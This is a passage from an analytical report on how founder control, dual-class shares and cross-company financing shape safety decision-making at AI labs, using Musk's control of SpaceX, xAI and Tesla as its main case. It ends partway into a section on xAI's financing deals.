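# Founder control and cross-company financing as risks for AI safety governance

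## How companies are controlled and what counts as a safety decision

AI safety governance is the set of rules and offices through which an AI company decides whether a model is safe enough to build, use and sell. Most companies that train the most capable models are corporations or belong to one, so company law determines who makes these decisions and who can overrule them. At some, a single founder holds enough votes to choose the board of directors. A founder may also control other companies that fund the AI company, supply it or sell its products, in which case the people at each company who might object all answer to the same person.

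Elon Musk's companies are the clearest case of founder control and cross-company financing. Musk founded the AI lab xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023. It merged with his social network X in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX acquired the combined business in February 2026. He also runs the carmaker Tesla, which has invested $2 billion in xAI, and he holds about 45% of SpaceX's shares but roughly 82% of its votes, according to Occhino (2026), in *‘Tap dancing through a minefield’*.

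### Shareholders, directors and officers

Shareholders own a corporation and elect its board of directors. The board appoints the officers, meaning the chief executive and other senior managers. The officers run the business, including the lab in an AI company.

Delaware's version of these rules matters most in the United States. *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a note in the Harvard Law Review, reports that 67% of Fortune 500 companies have incorporated there. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the company's charter gives that power to someone else. Holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove any director without giving a reason. The main exception is a board whose members serve staggered terms, where shareholders usually need cause to remove a director.

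Shareholders have no right to run the company themselves. According to a teaching text on Open Casebook, this responsibility belongs exclusively to the board, and every state has an equivalent of Delaware's rule. A pension fund with 5% of the votes that thinks a model is dangerous can write to the directors and vote against them at the next election, but it cannot order them to hold the model back. A shareholder with 60% of the votes cannot give that order either, but can replace the directors with people who will hold the model back.

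Boards also depend on officers for information. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and suitable experts, which is sensible in a company too large for its board to inspect. But directors may hear of a failed safety test only from the manager who wants to release the model.

In corporate law, a controlling shareholder, or controller, is a person who can decide what a company does. Since 2025, the Delaware Code has defined a controller as someone who has a majority of the votes in director elections, a right to choose most of the board, or at least a third of the votes plus enough managerial authority to have the same power in practice as a majority holder. Courts used to apply a looser test of whether someone had "actual control". *Influence Without Control* (2026) argues that the new test lets companies design control in advance, whereas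 judges previously determined it after the event.

The one-third line matters for founders whose influence exceeds their stake. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a document the company filed before selling shares to the public, puts Musk's holding in Tesla at about 20%. Delaware's definition would not make him Tesla's controller on that stake, however much the board deferred to him. (Tesla is a Texas company, so the comparison is only an illustration.)

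### Why the state of incorporation matters

A company can incorporate in one state and do all its work in another. American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's "internal affairs", meaning the relations among the company, its officers, its directors and its shareholders.

Whether an investor can block a merger can depend on which state's law applies. *Internal Affairs Doctrine Makes Delaware Law Apply* (2005) describes a dispute over Examen, a company with its headquarters in California but incorporated in Delaware. California law would have given one investor's class of shares a separate vote, and so the power to block a merger. Under Delaware law all the shareholders voted together, and the merger would probably pass. The court applied Delaware law, so the investor did not get a separate vote.

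The doctrine has limits because, as *Dormancy and Delaware* describes, the federal government, the states where a company operates and the state that chartered it each regulate part of what it does. SpaceX's 2024 move of its incorporation from Delaware to Texas changed the rules on what its directors owe shareholders and who can sue them, but it did not exempt Grok from laws that apply because of where people use it.

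### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors owe the company and its shareholders two main duties. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and forbids them to use their position for personal gain. It also forbids them to break the law for profit, so if a statute required a safety test, directors could not choose to skip it for profit without breaching this duty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding and to question what managers tell them.

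Delaware law holds directors to a low standard of care. According to *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide, courts intervene only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A company's charter can free directors from paying damages for gross negligence.

Courts also apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted properly. If most of the directors have no conflict of interest, and they decide with due care and in good faith, judges will not second-guess even a decision that turns out badly. This deference covers ordinary product decisions. Suppose a board reads that a new model helps with cyberattacks, questions the safety staff for two hours and votes to release it anyway. The rule would normally protect that vote, as it would a vote to shelve the model and forgo a billion dollars of revenue. Courts can apply a much stricter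 test, called entire fairness, to conflicted deals, and directors also have an oversight duty to watch for serious risks.

Officers also owe duties of loyalty and care. As agents of the company, they may have to comply with board decisions they disagree with, as the Delaware judge Travis Laster noted in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). A chief executive whose board votes to delay a model may therefore have to delay its release.

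### The safety decisions

A safety decision is a choice to train, test, release, restrict, pause or withdraw an AI model, or to disclose its risks. Company law treats these choices like other business decisions, which officers make within any limits the board has set. Companies publish only some details of how they divide this work, so the right-hand column below shows the usual pattern, and individual companies will differ.

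| Decision | What the company chooses | Who normally takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Whether to start or continue building a more capable model | Chief executive and heads of research; the board for very large spending |
| Testing | Which dangers to test for, and what counts as a failure | Safety and research staff, under a policy that senior officers approve |
| Release | Whether customers, or the company's own staff, may use the model | Senior officers, on advice from safety staff |
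| Restriction | Which users get which functions, and what the model must refuse | Product and safety staff |
| Pause | Whether to stop a training run or a test | Research and safety staff in an emergency; senior officers for longer stops |
| Withdrawal | Whether to take a released model out of use | Senior officers |
| Disclosure | What to tell the public and the authorities about risks and incidents | Senior officers and lawyers, within legal requirements |

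Many developers have tied some of these choices to written policies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they share capability thresholds. These are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new safeguards. A threshold commits the company before it faces the pressure of a launch. Someone must still judge whether a model has crossed it, and some companies state more clearly than others who makes that judgement.

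OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, oversees important changes to the policy. Jay Peters of The Verge reported in 2024 that OpenAI had given its board safety committee authority to delay a release. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) similarly commits the lab to develop or release a model only if the lab judges the risks acceptable. It mentions "risk owners" who handle identified risks and watch for incidents, but it does not name the person or body that makes the final judgment, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone besides the top executive has a say.

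Some decisions have to be made before executives can weigh in. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a procedure in which automated monitors alert OpenAI's safety, security and research teams to worrying activity. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must immediately pause the training run or test. Because the company decided in advance when to pause, staff only have to determine whether the alarm is false.

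Disclosure affects every other decision on the list, because outsiders cannot object to a test result they never see. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival lab Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" (Fortune, 2025). Marks had a competitor's interest in criticizing xAI, but he also said he could not tell which tests xAI had run or whether it had run them properly, and outsiders cannot check either without a report.

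### One delay in two companies

Suppose a lab plans to release a model in two weeks, and a late test suggests that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the lab is an ordinary company, with thousands of shareholders and a chief executive who owns few shares, people can object to the release at five points.

1. The testers can report a failure and refuse to rerun the test under easier conditions until the model passes.
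2. The head of safety can recommend a delay, in writing.
3. The chief executive can accept the recommendation, which settles the matter. If not, the head of safety can appeal to the board, provided the company gives safety staff a route to it.
4. The board, or a committee with the necessary power, can order the delay. It can dismiss a chief executive who resists.
5. Shareholders can vote against the directors or sue them. Either will probably come long after the launch, and a suit would meet the business judgment rule.

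Regulators, customers and lenders may apply pressure from outside if they find out. Within the company, the fourth point matters most, because only the board can overrule the chief executive within two weeks.

If the chief executive is a founder with a majority of the shareholder votes, the testers and the head of safety can still object, and the directors can still vote for a delay. But the founder can then replace those directors.

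Musk could replace a majority of SpaceX's board very quickly. The company's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders elect 51% of the directors. SpaceX disclosed that Musk held 93.6% of this class in May 2026. Class B holders can remove, without cause, the directors they elect and fill the empty seats. They can do both by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. The investors' association CII (2026) pointed out that Musk's majority of the overall vote also lets him elect the remaining directors.

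The board also cannot dismiss Musk, because only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman. He can therefore lose those posts only by voting against himself, as pension funds complained in a letter that Fortune (2026) described. This gives him more protection than ordinary majority control, under which a board can at least dismiss the founder as chief executive before the founder replaces the board.

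A founder may never need to use these powers, because directors who know they would lose a vote may not call one. They can still resign publicly or record their dissent, which could embarrass the founder and help a later lawsuit, but neither stops the launch.

Founder control can also make it easier to be cautious. A founder whose job is secure can hold back a profitable model for a year even if every other investor objects, while an ordinary chief executive might be fired for trying. But the same control protects the founder's reckless decisions as well as careful ones.

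### Harm to shareholders and harm to the public

A controlling founder can do two different kinds of damage. The founder can take value from other shareholders, for instance by having a company they own 20% of overpay for something from a company they own 80% of. The founder can also impose risk on the public, for instance by releasing a model that helps people build weapons.

Company law has special rules for controllers, which cover deals between the controller and the company, and acts that bring the controller a benefit the other shareholders do not share. Boards often give such deals to special committees of directors who have no stake in them. *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement* (Betz, 2026) reports that such committees at Tesla and SpaceX considered merging the two companies in the autumn of 2026, and that the talks ended in December because the committees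 could not agree on valuation and other key terms. This shows that committees inside Musk's companies can let a deal fail, but it is only weak evidence of how they would fare against his open opposition, because Musk had said that his conflict of interest kept him out of the talks.

A hasty release usually triggers none of this, because if it raises profits, every shareholder gains in proportion and a court has no conflict to examine. That may change when a founder controls several companies. If a lab released a model early because the founder's carmaker needed it, the founder would gain something that the lab's other investors did not, and the rules on conflicts might apply. Even then, a court would ask whether those investors got a fair deal, not whether the release was safe for everyone else.

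In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a shareholder tried another way to hold Meta's directors responsible for public harm under company law. Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of Meta's equity but held a majority of its votes. The shareholder, James McRitchie, alleged that Zuckerberg had put engagement ahead of users' safety by refusing changes to Facebook's algorithm that would have reduced misinformation and violent content. McRitchie argued that most investors own a bit of the whole economy, so Meta's directors owed them a duty not to damage it.

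Laster took the factual allegations as true, as judges do at that stage, and dismissed the case. Directors owe their duties to their own company and to its shareholders as investors in that company. He described the underlying problem as one of externalities, which are costs an activity imposes on outsiders. A factory that pollutes to save money keeps all the savings, while its owners bear only a small part of the damage. Company law leaves the remedy to other tools, such as regulation and taxes.

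CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that the ruling leaves boards free to reduce harm to outsiders, even though shareholders cannot compel them to. Laster himself noted that a company could write broader duties into its charter. But at a controlled company, the founder chooses the directors who decide whether to reduce such harm.

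The two harms overlap when the company pays for the damage through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. A prudent board will then delay a dangerous model for purely commercial reasons. This incentive weakens as the possible disaster gets larger, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a company is worth $100 billion, an accident that costs the world $10 trillion can cost its shareholders at most $100 billion, the same as one that only bankrupts the company.

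The question is therefore what can stop or change a controlling founder's safety decisions when most of the danger falls on people who own no shares. Rules against self-dealing might help indirectly by blocking a deal that would have funded a reckless lab. A direct check requires someone who learns of the decision in time and has the power to halt it, and the founder must not be able to take that power away.

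## How dual-class shares and business groups separate control from ownership

In a company with one vote per share, a founder with 30% of the shares casts 30% of the votes and bears 30% of any loss. Dual-class shares and chains of companies let a founder hold most of the votes while bearing only a small part of the losses. Economists call this gap between voting power and economic stake the wedge.

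### How a small stake can carry a majority

Imagine a company whose founder holds shares with ten votes each, while everyone else holds shares with one vote. If the founder's shares are a fraction x of the total, the founder's fraction of the votes is:

10x / (10x + 1 − x)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder with just over 1/11 of the equity, or about 9.1%, can outvote everyone else combined. With twenty votes per founder share, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the other shares carry no votes, any stake is enough.

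A founder can also separate control from ownership with ordinary shares, by stacking companies in a pyramid. Suppose the founder owns just over half of company 1, which owns just over half of company 2, and so on. The founder controls every company, because each one votes its majority stake in the next as the founder wants. But the founder's economic stake roughly halves at every step, to about 0.5^n in company n. That is about 12.5% in the third company and 3% in the fifth.

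*Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) describes examples from the 1990s. Li Ka-shing's family in Hong Kong owned 35% of a company that owned 44% of the group's main operating business, which gave the family about 15% of that business. Sweden's Wallenberg family combined a business group with dual-class shares. Its trusts held about 20% of the equity in a holding company, Investor, which had about 95% of the votes in the appliance maker Electrolux but less than 7% of its equity. The trusts' economic stake in Electrolux was therefore below 1.4%.

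Companies can also own shares in each other. If a controller owns 10% of each of two companies, and each company owns 41% of the other, the controller directs 51% of the votes in both. The controller's economic stake in each company is about 17%, which is 10% divided by the 59% of shares that the controller and outsiders hold.

Musk's companies do not form a pyramid of this kind. He holds shares directly in both SpaceX and Tesla, and SpaceX owns xAI. Tesla has one class of shares, so his votes there roughly match his stake of about 20%. His share of the votes at SpaceX exceeds his stake because the company has two share classes.

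### SpaceX's share classes

SpaceX sold Class A shares, with one vote each, to the public in June 2026. Musk and a small group of insiders hold the Class B shares, with ten votes each. According to the ownership table in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk had 849.5 million of the 6,932.5 million Class A shares and 5,569.1 million of the 5,952.8 million Class B shares before the offering, with his holdings and the totals counted the same way.

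- Musk's votes: 849.5 million + (10 × 5,569.1 million) = 56.54 billion
- All votes: 6,932.5 million + (10 × 5,952.8 million) = 66.46 billion
- Musk's voting power: 56.54 / 66.46 = 85.1%

The same holdings were 49.8% of the shares, so the wedge was about 35 percentage points.

Both of Musk's percentages depend on which shares count as his. He can vote about 1,302 million restricted Class B shares, but he keeps them only if SpaceX meets performance and other conditions. Another 350 million had not yet been issued, but Musk had options to buy them, and American disclosure rules treat shares as already held if a person can buy them through options within 60 days. The table below applies each way of counting to SpaceX's stated post-offering share totals, including the extra shares that its underwriters had an option to buy.

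| What counts as Musk's | Economic stake | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Only shares he has fully earned, if the restricted shares never vest | 40.2% | 77.9% |
| Those and the restricted shares | 46.1% | 82.3% |
| Those, the restricted shares and the options | 47.5% | 83.2% |

The middle row shows the votes Musk could cast after the offering. The restricted shares carry about a fifth of all votes in SpaceX, so a large part of his voting power comes from shares he may never earn.

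These choices explain why published figures for his stake differ so much. The 48.4% in Reuters' *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026) includes the restricted shares and the options. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) puts his economic stake at about 42%, which is close to what he held before the offering, excluding the restricted shares.

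Issuing more shares will not easily dilute Musk's voting power. SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, which makes an AI coding agent, and the deal reduced his voting power by less than one percentage point, according to The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX's charter also authorises 10 billion non-voting Class C shares, which the company could use to buy other businesses without reducing his voting power.

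### What the charter adds

Musk's ten-vote shares would give him control under ordinary rules, and SpaceX's charter strengthens that control. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, so they choose five members of a board of eight. Only they can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. They must also approve certain mergers and sales, and any change to the rights of Class B shares. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and entities that the charter permits.

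These terms would matter most if Musk sold shares. A Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so selling would reduce his votes. But he could sell until he owned about 12% of SpaceX, all of it in Class B, and still have a majority of the overall vote. He needs only a majority of the Class B shares to choose most of the board and block his own dismissal. Other people held about 477 million Class B shares after the offering. If they kept them, Musk could retain both powers with about 3.6% of the company.

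The charter lets Class B holders elect their directors for as long as any Class B shares exist, with no fixed end date. Musk can pass his shares to family members and certain trusts without converting them.

Some large investors objected before the offering. On May 13, 2026, the California pension fund CalPERS and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State wrote to Musk and two other executives. They argued that no company of this size had ever gone public in America with terms so favourable to its management (Tully, 2026, *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*). They complained that Musk would have 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. They also objected to limits on shareholder lawsuits and to SpaceX's use of an exemption for controlled companies, which frees it from stock exchange rules requiring a mostly independent board.

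The letter's signatories oversee more than $1 trillion, but the letter had no visible effect. They had worked from press reports, and every term they criticised appeared in the registration statement a week later. SpaceX then raised more than $85 billion. Investors who dislike a founder's terms can refuse to buy, but this works only if enough others refuse too.

### How the wedge changes a controller's choices

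Bebchuk and colleagues modelled a controller who must choose between two projects. Each project has a total value V. Part of that is a private benefit B, which only the controller enjoys, such as a favourable contract with another of the controller's businesses. All shareholders split the rest. A controller with an economic stake a therefore receives:

a(V − B) + B

Suppose project Y is worth more in total, but project X has the larger private benefit. The controller prefers X, the worse project, whenever:

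V(Y) − V(X) < ((1 − a) / a) × (B(X) − B(Y))

The left side is the value lost by choosing the worse project. The right side is the extra private benefit multiplied by a factor that grows quickly as the stake shrinks. The factor is 1 for a 50% stake, 4 for a 20% stake, and 9 for a 10% stake.

If the extra private benefit equals 3% of the worse project's value, a controller with half the equity will accept a loss of up to 3% to get that benefit, while one with a tenth of the equity will accept a loss of up to 27%.

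The same logic applies to deciding whether to keep a business. A controller who owns 10% of the equity and gets a private benefit worth 5% of a division's value will refuse offers of up to 45% more than the division is worth, because a sale would end the whole private benefit and bring the controller only a tenth of the extra money. A founder who enjoys the influence of running an AI lab could therefore keep a company funding an unprofitable one for years.

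Musk now owns about 46% of SpaceX, which makes the factor 1.2, so the formula implies that his incentives at the company are fairly ordinary. If he sold down to 12%, the factor would be about 7, and at 3.6% it would be about 27. The charter would let him keep control of the board even as his stake fell to that level.

The factor also applies to private benefits that favour caution. A founder may want to avoid a disaster for reasons other than profit. If the founder values a cautious release at 3% of the company's value and owns 10% of the equity, they will give up as much as 27% of the company's value to be cautious. A large wedge gives more weight to whatever the founder personally wants, which may be safety, fame or beating a rival.

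### Moving value between companies

A person who controls two companies can also profit by tunneling, which means moving value from the one where he owns less to the one where he owns more. Suppose he owns a fraction *a* of the first company and *b* of the second. Each dollar he moves from the first to the second costs him *a* and gives him *b*, so he gains *b* − *a* per dollar.

Take a founder who owns 20% of a carmaker and 60% of an AI lab. The carmaker overpays the lab by $100 million for software.

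- The founder loses $20 million through the carmaker and gains $60 million through the lab, for a net gain of $40 million.
- The carmaker's other shareholders lose $80 million.
- The lab's other shareholders gain $40 million.

The transfer creates no value, but the founder profits from it. The founder would profit even if most of the money were wasted along the way. As long as more than $33.3 million of the $100 million reached the lab, the founder's 60% share of it would exceed the founder's $20 million loss at the carmaker.

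A controller can tunnel without any payment, by sending staff, data or a business opportunity to the preferred company. In its charter, SpaceX gives up its claim to certain opportunities that come to its directors, even ones it might reasonably have pursued itself. This makes it harder for SpaceX's shareholders to object if a director takes such an opportunity elsewhere.

The formula shows one incentive, but a controller may have others that point the opposite way. Musk owns a larger share of SpaceX than of Tesla, so on stakes alone he would lose about 26 cents on every dollar that SpaceX overpaid for Tesla. But The Motley Fool pointed out that his Tesla pay package rewards him for a higher acquisition price, and that a merger would let him control Tesla with SpaceX's votes. The merger talks that ended in December 2026 depended partly on this price. *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX,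 in Major Defeat* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors and advisers expected Tesla's shareholders to want a premium of around 20%.

Neither formula includes harm to the public. The project-choice formula compares what two projects are worth to the company and its controller, and the tunneling formula includes only shareholders' gains and losses. If a founder owned an entire AI lab, the ownership share a would be 1 and there would be no wedge between ownership and control. The founder would then always choose the project worth more to the lab, even if it was a hasty release that endangered millions of people, unless the lab had to pay for the damage or the founder personally cared about it.

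xAI's data centres have already raised the problem of costs to outsiders. Sulaeman (2026), in *SpaceX's investors are giving up control to buy into Musk's vision*, argued that xAI used gaps in environmental rules to build quickly with fossil-fuel power, and so shifted costs onto communities around the world, aquifers and the atmosphere. Public shareholders had little power to object. But they also stood to profit from the speed, so more votes for them would not necessarily have helped the people who bear those costs.

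### Evidence from dual-class companies

Dual-class shares have become common at the companies most like AI labs. Adams and Ferreira studied 3,290 American companies that went public between 2000 and 2025 and found that the proportion with unequal voting rights rose from about 10% to about 35%. Dual-class firms made up close to 95% of the market value of technology companies that went public in 2025.

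Founders account for most of this rise. Aggarwal, Eldar, Hochberg and Litov (2022), whose work Adams and Ferreira review, found that dual-class companies under founder control rose from 3% of new listings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019. Founders got more control when private capital was plentiful, because they could threaten to stay private. AI founders have had access to a great deal of private capital.

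Economists have mostly asked whether a wedge between insiders' votes and their equity makes a company worth less. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, compiled the first comprehensive list of American dual-class firms, covering 1995 to 2002. Insiders at these firms held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. In simple comparisons, Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets, was higher when insiders held more of the equity and lower when they held more of the votes.

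That could be because a wedge lowers value, or because different kinds of company choose dual-class shares. Gompers and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using traits that predict a dual-class structure but supposedly do not affect value, such as being named after a person. The result for votes then largely lost statistical significance, while the result for economic stakes mostly held up. Adams and Ferreira doubt the method because companies named after a person often still have the founder or the founder's family around, which may affect value directly. The more reliable finding is that insiders run companies better when they own more of them. This fits the project-choice model, in which the distortion depends on the controller's stake.

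Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) looked for the ways in which a wedge might cost shareholders money. By Adams and Ferreira's account, they used 503 dual-class firms between 1995 and 2003, in which insiders held on average 67% of the votes and 39% of the equity. Where insiders had more votes relative to their stake:

- investors put a lower value on each extra dollar of the company's cash;
- chief executives earned more;
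- share prices reacted worse to acquisitions, and companies were less likely to abandon the deals that investors disliked;
- large capital spending added less to shareholder value.

The study did not establish cause and effect. It also combined voting power and economic stake in a single ratio, so small stakes may explain the results better than large voting power does. The finding on acquisitions is still relevant to safety because it concerns how controlling shareholders respond to criticism. If a founder whose voting power far exceeds their economic stake goes ahead with an acquisition after the share price drops, they may also give little weight to outside objections to a model release.

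The effect of dual-class shares on a company's value seems to change as the company ages. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022) followed companies that went public from 1980 to 2019. In the later version that Adams and Ferreira describe, they matched 563 dual-class firms to similar single-class firms. At the end of the first year, Tobin's q averaged 3.20 for the dual-class firms and 2.81 for their matches, a premium of about 14%. From the seventh year, the dual-class firms had a discount of about 0.2.

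Only companies with founder-managers younger than 49 had the early premium. Over the first eight years, insiders' average economic stake fell from 44% to 34%, while the wedge grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. The later discount occurred mainly in companies whose wedge had widened. The early premium does not prove that founder control creates value, because investors may have been keen enough on some companies to accept both a high price and dual-class terms.

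Kim and Michaely (2019) found a similar pattern in 920 dual-class firms between 1971 and 2015. Young firms traded at about 9% more than comparable companies, but their relative valuations fell as they matured. When mature firms announced plans to merge their share classes, their shares rose by 4.4%, while young firms' shares did not react to the same news. Yet only 15% of the firms that listed between 1994 and 2015 had merged their classes by the end of that period.

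SpaceX fits this pattern awkwardly. It was newly listed in 2026 but was already 24 years old, and Musk was over 49.

### Do dual-class founders keep their jobs longer?

Dual-class shares do not seem to keep chief executives in office much longer. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) compared 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. The median chief executive stayed for 5.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. Acquisitions explained the whole gap, because other companies bought 32% of the single-class companies but only 16% of the dual-class ones. The annual chance of a chief executive leaving for any other reason was 7.0% at dual-class companies and 7.6% at single-class ones. Poor performance accounted for a similar share of departures in both groups.

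Adams and Ferreira found much the same in 466 dual-class companies. They also found that dual-class boards were about the same size as other boards and had about the same proportion of non-executive directors. This weakens the simple view that founders use extra votes to stay in office regardless of how the company performs.

This evidence is less reassuring for AI safety. These studies measure performance by returns and profits, so they do not show whether a founder would leave over a dangerous release. A founder can also give up the top job but keep the votes, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin did at Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2019. And most dual-class charters do not give founders the personal protection against dismissal that Musk has at SpaceX.

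Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2015), whom Adams and Ferreira discuss, argued that separating votes from economic stakes can make it easier to replace a founder. They reasoned that a buyer would need fewer shares to take control, so the two sides would have less to bargain over and a better owner would be more likely to take charge. This depends on the founder being able to sell the votes. At SpaceX, a buyer of Musk's Class B shares would normally receive ordinary Class A shares, so Musk cannot simply sell control along with a small block of stock.

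### Evidence from business groups

Research on business groups has tested more directly for tunneling. *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, 2002) examined how profits at Indian companies changed when an industry had a good year. If a family was moving money around its group, a good year at a company where it owned little should also have raised profits at companies where it owned more. The study found this pattern, mostly in items outside the companies' normal operations, where transfers are easier to hide. Siegel and Choudhury (2012) re-examined the method and argued that differences in business strategy could produce similar results, so the Indian evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

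*Tunneling or Value Added?* (Bae, Kang and Kim, 2002) examined acquisitions by companies in South Korea's family-run groups, the chaebol. The buyer's share price fell on average, so its minority shareholders lost money. The controlling family still tended to gain, because the purchase raised the value of other companies in its group. A founder may have the same reason to have one of their companies rescue another.

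Groups can also be useful where banks and stock markets work badly, because they can move money from a mature business to a promising new one that no outsider would fund. Khanna and Palepu (2000) found that in India, performance first fell as groups became more diversified, then rose among the most diversified. This argument is weaker for Musk's companies, because American capital markets are much deeper than India's were in the 1990s and AI labs have raised large sums from outsiders. It would be stronger for research that investors avoid because it is unprofitable, including some safety research.

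Dharmapala and Khanna argue for common control on a different ground, that it can lead one company to take account of harm it does to another. Suppose the founder with 60% of an AI lab and 20% of a carmaker is considering releasing a model that would earn the lab $100 million but cost the carmaker $400 million in lost sales. An independent lab would release it, but the founder would hold it back because the release would bring them a gain of $60 million and a loss of $80 million.

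But if the carmaker lost only $200 million, the founder's share of that loss would be $40 million, leaving the founder with a net gain of $60 million. The release would go ahead even though the two companies together would lose money on it. The founder's calculation would also leave out any harm to people outside the group.

### Founder vision and expiry dates

The main argument for founder control is that outsiders cannot recognise a good idea until it has worked. Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, argue that founders want control so that they can pursue plans whose value they cannot prove to investors. Investors who could dismiss a founder during the first bad years would end some of the best projects too early. When the plan works, the other shareholders benefit in proportion to their holdings.

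Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, accept that this may be true when a company first lists, but they object to making the structure permanent. A founder's special insight tends to fade as markets change, and the founder's stake often shrinks, which worsens the founder's incentives. The founder will still keep the extra votes, because giving them up means losing all the private benefits of control in return for only a fraction of the gain in share price. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that dual-class shares expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

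The evidence on company age favours Bebchuk and Kastiel on the timing, but it also gives Goshen and Hamdani some support, since it is young founders whose companies start with a premium. Individual cases settle little, because examples exist on both sides. *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Tian, 2026) cites Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders, whose extra votes helped them fund bets that took a decade to pay off, and many others whose votes protected failure.

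Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934, when they were very common, providing rare evidence of what happens when a government removes the extra votes. Adams and Ferreira report that Moortgat and colleagues (2025) found that share prices rose at companies that had adopted dual-class shares after their founding, and fell slightly at those that had been founded with them.

Musk has described his need for control partly as a matter of safety. In arguing for more votes at Tesla, he said he was not comfortable "building a robot army here and then being ousted" on the advice of firms that tell investors how to vote. Giving him more votes makes everyone safer if he is the person best suited to control such robots, but makes the mistake harder to correct if he is not. Goshen and Hamdani's argument does not help decide which is the case. When a founder is wrong about a product, the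 losses fall on him and the investors who chose to back him, but a mistake about a dangerous model also harms people who never agreed to take the risk.

### What carries over to AI safety

Nearly all of these studies measure gains and losses to shareholders. A company that profits from releasing a dangerous model would look well run by most of their measures, at least until something went wrong. The studies therefore cannot show whether founder-controlled labs make safer decisions than other labs.

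Studies find that controllers with small stakes have stronger reasons to pursue their personal aims, may be less responsive to investors' objections, and rarely give up their extra votes. At an AI company, this makes safety depend more heavily on one person's judgment, whether good or bad.

Expiry dates would also have little effect on the decisions that AI companies face now. If SpaceX had adopted a seven-year limit when it listed, Musk's extra votes would last until June 2033. After they expired, he would still have about 46% of the votes if he had sold no shares and SpaceX had issued few new ones. That would usually be enough to win when many small shareholders do not vote.

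## How Elon Musk's companies financed xAI

xAI spends far more than it earns. SpaceX reports xAI and X together as its AI segment, which had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A year earlier the loss was $1.6 billion. Most of the increase came from research and development, where spending rose from $1.2 billion to $5.1 billion, largely on chips and computing. SpaceX's satellite internet business made an operating profit of about $4.4 billion in 2025, which would not have covered the AI loss.

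A lab with losses this large depends on its funders, and a funder who can refuse it money has some influence over what it does. The table lists the main deals that financed xAI or moved its debts.

| Date | Deal | Amount | Who approved it | Who had a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2025 | xAI buys X from X's shareholders, paying in xAI shares | $45 billion, including debt | Two companies under Musk's control | Musk |
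| July 2025 (reported) | SpaceX agrees to buy shares from xAI | $2 billion | Two companies under Musk's control | Musk |
| 2025 onward | xAI leases computing equipment from Valor, an investment firm | $20.2 billion over the leases' life | xAI, with a guarantee from SpaceX or a subsidiary | Antonio Gracias, who runs Valor and is a SpaceX director |
| 16 January 2026 | Tesla agrees to buy shares from xAI | $2 billion | Tesla's audit committee, under company policy | Musk |
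| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI from its shareholders, paying in SpaceX shares | $250 billion | Two companies under Musk's control | Musk |
| By March 2026 | Banks lend to SpaceX, which pays off older debts of X and xAI | $20 billion | SpaceX and the banks | No one on the banks' side |
| 12 March 2026 | Tesla receives SpaceX shares instead of xAI shares | The same $2 billion | The SpaceX–xAI merger agreement set the terms | Musk |

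### X and the first SpaceX investment

When xAI bought X, both businesses became subsidiaries of a new parent company, X.AI Holdings. IFR, a capital markets publication, put the price at $45 billion. In his announcement, Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting $12 billion of debt. On those figures, X's shareholders received about 29% of the combined company.

The merger brought xAI no new cash. xAI gained X's users, data and advertising revenue, and took on debt from Musk's 2022 purchase of X, then called Twitter.

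Neither company was publicly traded, so investors had no market price to compare with Musk's valuations. A board has to approve a merger, but Musk controlled both companies. One xAI investor told Reuters at the time that Musk had not asked investors for approval.

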